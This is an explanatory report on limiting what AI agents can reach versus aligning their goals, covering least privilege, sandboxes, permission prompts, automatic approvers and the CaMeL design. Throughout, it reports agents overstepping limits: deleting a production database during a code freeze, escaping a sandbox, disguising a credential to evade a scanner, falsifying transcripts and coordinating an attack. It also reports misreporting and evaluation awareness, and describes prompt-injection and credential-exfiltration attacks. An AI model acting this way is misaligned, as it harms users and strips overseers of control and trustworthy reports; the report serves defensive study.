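# Limiting what a possibly misaligned AI model can reach, compared with fixing its goals

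## How limiting a model's reach differs from changing its goals

Exposure reduction means lowering the risk from an AI model by limiting what it can read, change, contact or spend, whatever its goals are. Goal alignment means training and testing a model so that it pursues what its developers and users intend. For example, a company that lets an AI system handle its invoices can keep the system away from the bank account, or it can try to make sure the system would never misuse the account. Most developers do some of both. The two approaches are easy to confuse because they serve the same purpose, but they fail in different ways and have different drawbacks.

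The distinction began to matter in practice when models began to act. An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps, whereas a chatbot only answers in text. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies its instructions, tools and limits. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries describe the usual design as a language model connected to external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows, which runs without continuous human intervention and sometimes launches other agents to do parts of the job. An agent can delete a file or make a payment by mistake, while a chatbot's mistake is wrong text that a person still has to act on.

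### Misalignment, and why it is hard to detect

A model is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers and users intend, even without malice. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent tasked with maximising a server's uptime, which might switch off security updates because they need reboots. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a real case reported by ABC News, in which an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted time and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it.

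Training can produce the same pattern. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model practises tasks and receives a reward for results. If it earns the reward in a way the designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking, and nobody notices, training strengthens the habit.

Testing a model before using it shows how it behaves, but the developer still has to infer its goal. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can produce the same transcripts as one that behaves well in general. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 appeared to largely distinguish evaluations from real use. The effects on behaviour were modest so far, though behaviour outside the tests matters most. Reading a model's written reasoning helps only in part, since Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 did not always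 state its awareness of being evaluated. The same model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goal, and Anthropic's analyses of its internal activity indicated that it was aware at the time that the actions were transgressive.

Rare behaviour is also hard to rule out by testing. A developer who wants 95% confidence that a model attempts something harmful in fewer than one run in 10,000 needs about 30,000 test runs without an incident. The tests also have to resemble real work closely enough for the result to apply to it.

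In its assessment of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents involving model behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. Exposure reduction appeals to developers facing this kind of uncertainty because they can start on it before anyone has established what the model's goals are.

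### Five tactics and where they come from

Most of the ideas behind limiting a model's reach are about fifty years old. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder gave eight design principles for keeping people's data apart on shared computers. One was least privilege, under which every program and every user should work "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They compared it to the military rule of "need-to-know". Their main reason for it was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. This reason doesn't depend on anyone's motives, so it also applies to a model whose motives nobody can read.

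Permission scoping, the most direct use of the principle, means granting an agent only the files, accounts and actions its task needs. For instance, a calendar assistant might see only the meetings of the person who asked. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list two typical design faults: a calendar bot with access to all meeting data and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The system also has to keep checking permissions after granting them. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted a check on every access to every object, because authority changes. The agencies describe agents whose permissions the system checks only at start-up, which lets an attacker exploit an outdated approval.

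Narrow tool access means giving an agent a few specific functions instead of a general one such as a command line or web browser. A shop's customer-service agent might have a function that looks up one order by its number, but no way to query the whole customer database. Tool access determines what the agent can do to the things that scoping lets it touch. The approach descends from what Saltzer and Schroeder called fail-safe defaults, the rule that access should rest on explicit permission. If a tool is missing from a list of allowed tools, somebody soon notices because the agent stops, but a tool missing from a list of forbidden ones may go unnoticed because the agent carries on.

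A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program's effects inside it. For example, an agent can edit a slide presentation on a virtual computer in the cloud, a use mentioned in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The theory goes back to Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). The confinement problem is how a customer can run somebody else's program on private data and be certain that the program cannot pass the data on. Lampson's list of possible leaks starts with obvious ones, such as a file that the program's owner collects later. Less obviously, the program could encode data in the bill for its services. It could also vary how heavily it used the machine, so that another program could read a message in the changing speed of the system. Lampson called routes like this last one, which nobody built for communication, covert channels.

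Forbidding a program to call any other program would be enough to confine it. Lampson judged this "quite impractical", since even innocuous requests to the operating system can leak information. He proposed instead that anything a confined program calls must be either confined or trusted. A sandbox's weak point is still the unconfined services it calls. If several sandboxes share a service, such as a store of software packages, the developer is trusting that service, even if no one has thought about it. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly advised keeping shared mechanisms to a minimum, because each one is a potential path for information between users.

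A rate limit is a cap on how much an agent can do, send or spend in a given time. An email assistant limited to twenty messages an hour may still embarrass its owner, but it cannot write to a thousand contacts in a morning. Lampson applied the same idea to covert channels. Blocking one completely might be expensive, he wrote, and a customer willing to accept some leakage could limit the channel's capacity instead. For example, a bill in a suitably restricted format can carry only a few bits or tens of bits of stolen data. The same reasoning applies to egress, meaning data or requests that leave a protected system for an outside network. Something may still get through, but a rate limit restricts how much and gives people time to notice.

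Segmented deployment means giving different users or settings different levels of access to a model, often in stages. An employer might let ten people in the IT department try a scheduling agent that can only read calendars, and later give all staff a version that can move meetings. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend expanding in phases like this, and withdrawing access and autonomy after failures. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a precedent, an airline where a reservation agent can make and cancel bookings but only a boarding agent can print the passenger list. Segmentation fits least privilege less closely than the other tactics do, because it mainly restricts who can direct the model and where, and a single run by an approved user may still have wide reach.

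The old principle is also harder to apply to agents than to ordinary software. The programmer of a payroll system can list in advance what the system needs. Much of an agent's appeal is that nobody has to specify the steps, so someone has to estimate "the least set necessary". If the estimate is too low, the agent fails at its task, and the people who depend on it have a reason to grant it more access.

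### Access limits, training, instructions and monitoring

Access limits are one of four ways to control an agent's behaviour, along with training, instructions and monitoring, and discussions of AI safety often fail to distinguish them. In the gym case, a developer could train the model on booking tasks in which taking another customer's place loses reward. The developer could also write an instruction into the harness telling the agent to leave other customers' entries alone, or set up a monitor to watch the agent's actions and stop it at signs of tampering. Or the gym could build its system to refuse any change that one customer's account makes to another's entry. Training and instructions work only through the model's own behaviour. A monitor works if it detects the tampering in time. The access limit doesn't depend on the model's behaviour or on timely detection, provided that it has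 no flaw.

Instructions are especially easy to confuse with access limits because both take the form of rules, but instructions have the same kind of effect as training. Telling an agent not to open the payroll folder lowers the chance that it tries, while giving it an account that cannot open the folder makes any attempt fail. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives, and Anthropic's finding about Mythos 5 suggests that a model can recognise a boundary and cross it anyway.

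Monitoring, which means watching a model's actions or reasoning to detect and stop harm, is a separate approach. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed an early form called "compromise recording". Their example was a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can get the papers only by damaging the cabinet, and the owner will see the damage. They noted that computer systems rarely used this approach, because a clever attacker can undo the record along with the damage. That objection still applies. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined a July 2026 incident in which agents under test at OpenAI researched ways to tamper with their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained falsified passages, all small in scale. One remedy, itself an access limit,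 is to isolate agents so that they cannot write to the logs, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) divides the company's safeguards into monitoring, which detects concerning behaviour and allows a response; alignment, which reduces the likelihood of harmful or unauthorised actions; and security measures, which limit what AI systems can access or affect. These categories closely match the four levers, except that instructions have no category of their own. OpenAI has also described the safeguards that detect and contain misaligned actions as "a second layer of defense", in addition to a very high standard of alignment. By contrast, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put resilience, reversibility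 and containment ahead of efficiency.

Some of this difference comes from who is writing and for whom. OpenAI can retrain its models, but a hospital or bank that buys an agent usually cannot, so it has to rely on access limits, instructions and monitoring.

### A simple model of breach risk

A short formula shows how training and access limits combine. Call each launch of an agent on a task a run. Let *a* be the probability that a run attempts a harmful act, and *b* the probability that such an attempt passes the boundary. A single run then causes a breach with probability *ab* and stays safe with probability 1 − *ab*. If *N* runs are independent of one another, all of them stay safe with probability (1 − *ab*)^*N*. The chance of at least one breach is therefore

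P = 1 − (1 − *ab*)^*N*

Suppose that one run in a thousand attempts something harmful, that one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and that there are 100,000 runs.

| Situation | *a* | *b* | Chance of at least one breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.001 | 0.01 | about 63% |
| Attempts cut tenfold | 0.0001 | 0.01 | about 9.5% |
| Successes per attempt cut tenfold | 0.001 | 0.001 | about 9.5% |
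| Both cut tenfold | 0.0001 | 0.001 | about 1% |

At the starting point, any single run is very safe, with a one in 100,000 chance of a breach, but the risk adds up over many runs. Running a model 100,000 times is plausible, since Wijk and colleagues report that one set of OpenAI experiments launched tens of thousands of agents.

The formula depends only on the product of *a* and *b*, so a tenfold improvement in alignment has the same effect as a tenfold improvement in the boundary. The choice between them therefore depends on which costs less and which the developer can verify. The boundary is easier to verify because it behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. However, Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, and that proving a system meets it means showing that the designers have anticipated every possible threat.

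The number of runs matters as much as either factor. When *ab* is small, P is close to 1 − e^(−*Nab*), where *Nab* is the expected number of breaches. *Nab* is 1 with the starting values and 0.01 after both cuts. With a million runs instead of 100,000, the starting values make a breach almost certain, and a tenfold cut in one factor only brings the chance back to 63%.

### Where the formula misleads

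The formula treats *b* as a fixed property of the boundary, but in practice *b* also depends on the particular model and rises with its capability. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate this with four-letter passwords. The 456,976 possible passwords may be enough against a person typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer trying a million a second gets through them all in under half a second. In the table, a tenfold rise in *b* would take the safest row from 1% back to 9.5%. *b* is also difficult to estimate, because many barriers fail through a mistake in how people built them, and the time it takes to find such a mistake is very hard to predict. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone can prevent breaches as agents improve.

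The assumption that agents will act independently is also weak. According to Wijk and colleagues, roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate in the July 2026 incident, and about 700 of them then took part in an attack on another company's systems. OpenAI concluded that pooling their work had made the agents much more capable than any one of them might have been alone.

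When agents share partial findings, *b* rises before any breach has happened. If one agent shares a complete route, the chance of a first breach stays the same, but a single breach can turn into hundreds. Sharing can also change *a*. OpenAI found that agents adopted goals from one another, so a run that would have behaved well alone may join in. The probability of at least one breach doesn't show these effects, so two systems with the same 10% risk can differ enormously in likely damage.

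*a* and *b* may also be linked. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those whose task was accidentally impossible. A limit that blocks something the task needs could have a similar effect, raising *a* while lowering *b*.

A further gap is harm that crosses no boundary. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and, while it is there, to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, as its permissions allow. To include such cases the formula needs another term, *c*, for the probability that a run does harm entirely within its granted access:

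P = 1 − (1 − *ab* − *c*)^*N*

If *c* is 0.00001 and there are 100,000 runs, a perfect boundary still leaves a 63% chance of harm. Lampson made this distinction in 1973, writing that a borrowed program could injure its user by leaking data or by failing to perform as advertised. He saw some hope of technical safeguards against leaks, but no general technical solution to bad performance short of certifying the program itself. For a modern model, that comes close to requiring proof of alignment.

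Exposure reduction can still lower *c* somewhat. Tighter permissions and narrower tools reduce the harm an agent can do, and a rate limit caps the size of that harm. But an agent needs some access to be useful, and it can still do whatever harm that access allows. Reducing that harm further requires a better-behaved model, or people and monitors to check the work before it takes effect.

### Cost and durability

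Two questions therefore matter for any limit on a real system: what did it cost, and would it hold against a more capable model?

Limiting a model's reach can take computing power, engineering time and human attention, delay research, or prevent the agent from doing some tasks. These burdens also affect safety, because people tend to loosen limits that get in their way. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and an attacker later gains all of that access. Saltzer and Schroeder made ease of use one of their eight principles for much the same reason. They wanted users to apply the protection routinely and correctly.

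How long a limit stays effective depends on how it works. A limit that relies on the model failing to find a flaw will weaken as models get better at finding flaws. A limit that removes the dangerous thing altogether, for example by never putting a password on the machine where the agent runs, gives a stronger model less to exploit. A lack of past breaches is weak evidence that a limit will last, because it could mean either that the limit is hard to get past or that the model seldom tested it.

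## Coding agents that must ask for permission

A coding agent writes software by editing files and running commands, often on a developer's computer and with the developer's accounts. Two of the best known are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both rely on permission scoping and add a middle option between granting and withholding a permission, which is to make the agent ask each time.

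### The Replit incident

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He was "vibe coding", describing the software in ordinary language and leaving the agent to write it. After about nine days the agent deleted the app's production database, the live one with real data. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and about 1,200 company profiles.

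Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody should change the system. The freeze existed only as instructions to the agent, including eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent could still write to the live database, because Replit then used a single database for both development and real data. Lemkin had not realised this. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent, when questioned, admitted running unauthorised commands and "panicking" at empty query results. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, and this agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), he tried the rollback anyway and it worked.

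Withholding write access to the production database would have prevented the deletion. The agent needed a database to experiment on, but it could have used a separate one. Within days, Replit's chief executive announced that the company would automatically separate development and production databases. Under Replit's current rules, the agent cannot modify the production database, and for most apps it reads live data through a read-only copy. The change causes little inconvenience because the app's owner can still edit live data by hand.

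The agent can still affect live data in one way. When a user publishes a new version of an app, Replit applies the agent's changes to the structure of the development database, such as a deleted column, to the production database. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so the protection depends on someone reading a warning. Separating the databases also doesn't enforce a code freeze. On July 20, Lemkin complained that the agent had broken the freeze again, within seconds of his posting that nobody could enforce one. Replit promised a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat, but SaaStr doubted this would be a true freeze.

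### The path of a single command

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a bug. The agent edits the code, and the next step is to upload the result to the team's shared repository with the command "git push". The model cannot run anything itself, so it outputs a request, and the harness controls what happens next.

According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness first checks the command against three lists of rules in a fixed order: deny, ask, allow. It applies the first rule that matches, even if a later one is more specific. If a company denies every command for its cloud provider, a developer therefore cannot use a narrower allow rule to permit the harmless ones. If the agent chains several commands, one denied command blocks the whole chain, and the chain runs without a prompt only if every command is allowed. A developer can also deny an entire tool, which hides it from the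 model.

A weakness of these rules is that they match the text of a command, not its effect. A rule against "git push" catches the command as the agent usually writes it, but can miss the same program called in a different way. Anthropic warns that such a rule isn't a security boundary around the program and directs developers to the sandbox for restrictions that must hold.

If no rule covers the push, Claude Code's manual mode shows the developer a prompt. The developer can approve the command once, approve that kind of command from then on, or refuse. In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, decides instead.

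An approved command may still run inside a sandbox, where the operating system limits what the command and any program it starts can access. By default, the command can write only to the project's folder, a temporary folder and any others the developer has added, and it needs approval to contact a new internet domain. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that a sandbox needs both file and network limits, because a compromised agent could send out sensitive files if its network access were not limited, and could escape the sandbox and gain network access if its file access were not limited.

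When the sandbox blocks a command, the agent may ask to run it again outside the sandbox. The developer decides in manual mode, and the classifier decides in auto mode. But an allow rule that matches the command also approves the second attempt, so a rule written to avoid permission prompts can also let the command run outside the sandbox. Administrators can switch off these retries. According to Anthropic, the sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands. If it cannot start, Claude Code carries on without it by default, though a setting makes the program exit instead. This default is nearly the opposite of the fail-safe defaults that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

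Codex has the same parts but starts from the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the default settings let the agent write only in its workspace and give it no network access, and a separate approval policy sets when it must ask to go further. The push in the example would need approval because it uses the network. Codex also makes the workspace folders that hold the version history and its own settings read-only. The cloud version provides passwords and other secrets only while it installs software and removes them before the agent starts work, which protects them from a more capable agent too.

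OpenAI applies stricter settings when its own staff use Codex. Its account (OpenAI, 2026) describes limits that administrators set and users cannot override, including a requirement to stay in the sandbox. The company allows traffic to expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Common commands that only display information run without approval.

### Approval fatigue

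A permission prompt protects the developer only if the developer reads it. Within weeks of launching Claude Code, Anthropic noticed approval fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention after too many prompts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. The figure had risen to 97% in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

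Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic's controlled experiment is better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were working in a test environment, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer with a real database, but that explains the low overall refusal rate better than it explains the decline over a session.

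People do examine some requests. When Claude presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual commands. Users may examine plans more closely because a plan comes only once and is written in readable language.

Fatigue also leads people to remove the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed programs that can run arbitrary code, which has much the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes similar habits among OpenAI's own staff. A sizable minority allowed every command that began with "python". One person's settings always allowed Codex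 to launch a second copy of itself with no sandbox and no approvals.

Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They have moved from checking each step to watching for trouble. Anthropic doubts this approach will last, because noticing an agent going off course gets harder as its commands grow more ambitious and as people run several agents at once.

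When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84%, because commands that stay inside the sandbox no longer need individual approval. In this case, a tighter limit on the agent's reach made the product more convenient, though someone still has to answer the remaining prompts.

### Automatic approvers

Both companies now let a model decide most of the remaining permission requests. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says the developers removed these so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision. Edits inside the project and actions that only read files mostly skip the check. Auto mode also ignores the broadest allow rules, which would otherwise let the riskiest commands bypass the classifier.

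Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review, which judges only requests to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate it with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer, which approves 713. After the seven refusals, the agent finds a safer route four times and stops to ask the user three times. Under manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

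The results below come from different tests, so only the first two rows are directly comparable.

| Approver | Test | Dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 1,053 dangerous commands, one per session | 13.6% |
| Claude Code auto mode | The same commands | 89% |
| Claude Code auto mode, earlier version | 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | 83% |
| Claude Code auto mode, earlier version | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 94.3% |
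| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic cases of an agent overstepping | 90.3% |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | 99.3% |

In the head-to-head test, auto mode let through about 11% of the dangerous commands, while the human testers let through about 86%. The earlier version's 17% miss rate is less certain because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

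The 17% miss rate also reflects Anthropic's choice to accept more risk in exchange for fewer interruptions. Auto mode runs a quick filter first, then a slower check on whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the 52 cases but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second check cut false alarms to 0.4%, measured on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic reasoned that the realistic alternative for many users was no check at all. It concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

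Evidence from real use is consistent with the experiment. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

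An automatic approver is a monitor placed at an access limit. Unlike a fixed rule, it can judge a user's intentions, but it works only when it recognises the danger. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, spent two weeks attacking auto mode with synthetic cases. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which an agent could mislead Auto-review, and they do not expect such systems to give firm guarantees. They add that Auto-review does not defend against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could make its requests look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions.

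Anthropic commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs that allows a rough comparison between approvers and training. The test used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file for the agent to read. Without an approver, the attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.09% of the time against the latest Claude models. With an approver, the rates fell to 5.83% and zero. The difference between the models was therefore much larger than the effect of either approver. The comparison is rough because the testers used their own browser software and had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and because OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

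### A model that kept trying

Permission systems usually judge one action at a time, which suits an agent that works for a few minutes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, released to some of the company's staff, that could work alone for very long periods. When a sandbox blocked this model, it often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

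In one case OpenAI tested the model on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions asked entrants to post publicly on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. A sandbox was supposed to block outside access, and earlier models had given up at that point. This model spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox and then published its entry. OpenAI closed the entry quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

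In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the software that ran an evaluation. A scanner blocked it after detecting a login credential in its command. The model then disguised the credential and tried again, saying in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it did this to get around the scanner. Each step could look acceptable on its own, although nobody would have approved the whole sequence.

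OpenAI paused access because of incidents like these, which its tests before deployment had not revealed. Some of the changes it then made were to the model. OpenAI had found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and training the model to remember them better kept it aligned for longer. Forgetting may help explain the GitHub entry, but it cannot explain why a model would evade a restriction while describing it. OpenAI also worked on the model's broader tendency to take unwanted actions without permission.

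OpenAI also changed the safeguards. A new monitor reviews the whole session for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction, and can pause the work and alert the user. OpenAI also gave users better tools for inspecting what the model had done. It turned the incidents into new tests, and found that improvement on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

To check the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model launched a copy of Codex with its protections turned off, although the task didn't require that. In another, it connected to several of its user's other machines without good reason and tried to reach colleagues' machines, but failed. In a third, it issued a command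 that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on one machine, but the command timed out. The last two cases might have looked worse with slightly different luck.

The replays are modest evidence. OpenAI gives no catch rate, and it notes that a replay may not reproduce the original behaviour, because models act partly at random and the recreated environments are imperfect. It also does not separate the effect of the new training from that of the monitor. OpenAI restored limited access and reported in July 2026 that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. That finding applies to this deployment, not to the test agents that breached the company Hugging Face the same month.

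### Harm within granted permissions

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested whether an agent would do harm with access it legitimately had. The researcher emailed a colleague to ask for help running a prompt in Claude Code. Among ordinary-looking steps, the prompt told the agent to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The colleague ran it. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude complied 24 times.

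The agent had the user's access, and the instruction came from the user. Anthropic argues that the model's training and classifiers had nothing unusual to detect, and that a human contractor would have done the same. It thinks only limits on the agent's surroundings would have worked, either by keeping the credentials out of reach or by blocking the outgoing message. But these limits must permit only narrow access. In Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for general office work, the sandbox allowed traffic to Anthropic's servers because the product cannot function without them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could use that route to make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic now accepts only requests that carry the session's own credential.

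A coding agent can also attempt harmful actions without an attacker. Anthropic's engineers run Claude Code with wide access to company systems, and Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode stopped. After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public site. In a long session, it tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 computing units and prepared deletions that would have destroyed training runs in progress. When asked to set up read-only billing access, it tried to use a role with full administrative control. Its permissions were broad enough that each attempt was worth blocking, and the last safeguard was a classifier with a known miss rate.

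Narrower permissions would have reduced that danger, but how much they hinder the agent depends on the work. Removing the agent's write access to live data had almost no effect on Replit's users, because building an app doesn't require it. Removing a coding agent's network access is more disruptive, since the agent then has to stop whenever it needs to download something. Trębacz and colleagues say that such restrictions often make long background sessions impossible and push people towards settings with no limits. Designs that fix an agent's tools in advance, such as CaMeL, involve the same trade-off.

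Restricting an agent's access also sacrifices more useful work as models improve, because a more capable agent can do more with each permission. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. That level of access is now routine, and the company says it makes its developers more productive. For high-stakes changes to production systems, it still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves, even in auto mode.

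## CaMeL, an agent design that narrows tool access

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, introduced CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning". Under CaMeL, an agent commits to a plan of tool calls before it reads anything an outsider could have written, and ordinary code enforces that plan. A coding agent, by contrast, usually keeps broad tools while a person or a classifier judges its requests one at a time. CaMeL is designed to protect against hostile text, and only some of that protection applies when the model itself is misaligned.

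### Prompt injection

The hidden instructions in the Trajectory Labs test are one form of prompt injection. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this form indirect, because the attacker plants the text where an agent will find it. In the direct form, the user types it in. The indirect form is the main worry for agents, because the user is the victim. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a stranger who emails somebody's AI assistant an instruction to forward all of that person's mail.

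An ordinary mail program would only display the message. A language model receives the user's request and the stranger's email as one stream of text and has to infer which part has authority.

Developers can train models to make this distinction, or filter and mark the outside text before the model reads it. These methods lower the risk without removing it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which attackers got past a combination of two such defences every time, and past 12 others with similar ease. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) cites a public competition in which some of the 272,000 attacks succeeded against each of the 13 frontier models tested, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. Even the lowest rate is a problem if an attacker can keep sending emails.

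### How CaMeL works

Suppose a user asks an agent to send Priya the budget and says her address is in Monday's meeting notes. An ordinary agent would open the notes and choose its next action with their full text in its context. CaMeL divides the work among two models and a program called an interpreter. Willison proposed the two-model arrangement in 2023.

The planning model sees only the user's request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which in this case might look roughly like this:

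```
notes   = read_file("Monday meeting notes")
address = ask_reader("What is Priya's email address?", notes)
budget  = read_file("Budget")
send_email(to=address, attachment=budget)
```

The planner never sees the notes or the address. It only arranges for whatever the second line returns to go into the fourth.

A second model, the quarantined model, does the reading in the second line and has no tools. If the notes contain a hidden instruction to forward all the user's files, this model may well be fooled, but it can only return a wrong value, and the program still sends one email with one attachment.

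The interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls itself. It labels every value with where it came from and who may read it, and the labels carry over to anything made from that value. For example, if Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small piece of code that allows or refuses the call after checking the tool, its inputs and their labels. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains why separating the models is not enough. An attacker who can edit the meeting notes could replace Priya's address with their own. The program would then run as planned and send the attacker the budget. A policy can prevent this by requiring that every recipient already has permission to read the attachment. But if Priya doesn't already have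 access to the budget, the policy also blocks the email the user wanted, and somebody has to approve it by hand.

### AgentDojo

Most of the evidence on designs like this comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and other colleagues published in 2024. It has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: 40 in an office workspace, 21 in Slack, 20 in travel booking and 16 in banking. It also has 35 attack goals, which it plants in emails, files and web pages that the agent reads. Pairing each task with each attack goal in the same setting gives 949 combinations. AgentDojo's code checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker achieved their goal.

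*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a banking task in which the agent must read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The notice raises the rent by 100, so the agent should change a standing order from 1,100 to 1,200. A planted instruction in the same file tells it to redirect another standing order, for a Spotify subscription, to the attacker's account. Both actions use the same tool, so removing it would prevent the agent from completing the task. Any protection has to come from limits on how the agent uses the tool.

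AgentDojo has become less useful as a test of security. Sharma and colleagues found that its standard attack no longer worked on their agent, even without a defence. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports the same for two current models on the banking tasks. The benchmark is now more informative about a defence's drawbacks than about the protection it provides.

### The cost in completed tasks

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks in the original tests and kept task performance comparable. Sharma and colleagues later ran CaMeL and several other systems on newer models and measured how much unneeded access each system left open. They generated 3,551 possible tool calls, most of which the tasks didn't need, and checked which ones each system would allow. They weighted the unneeded calls by potential harm, so an irreversible payment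 counted 27 times as much as a harmless read.

| System | Model making the decisions | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it | Unneeded access left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.6% | 64.9% | 9.0% |
| CaMeL | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.3% | 73.2% | 10.4% |
| Progent | Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.6% | 87.6% | 10.3% |
| Progent | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.6% | 82.5% | 13.1% |
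| Claude Code's auto mode | Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.4% | 89.0% | 30.1% |

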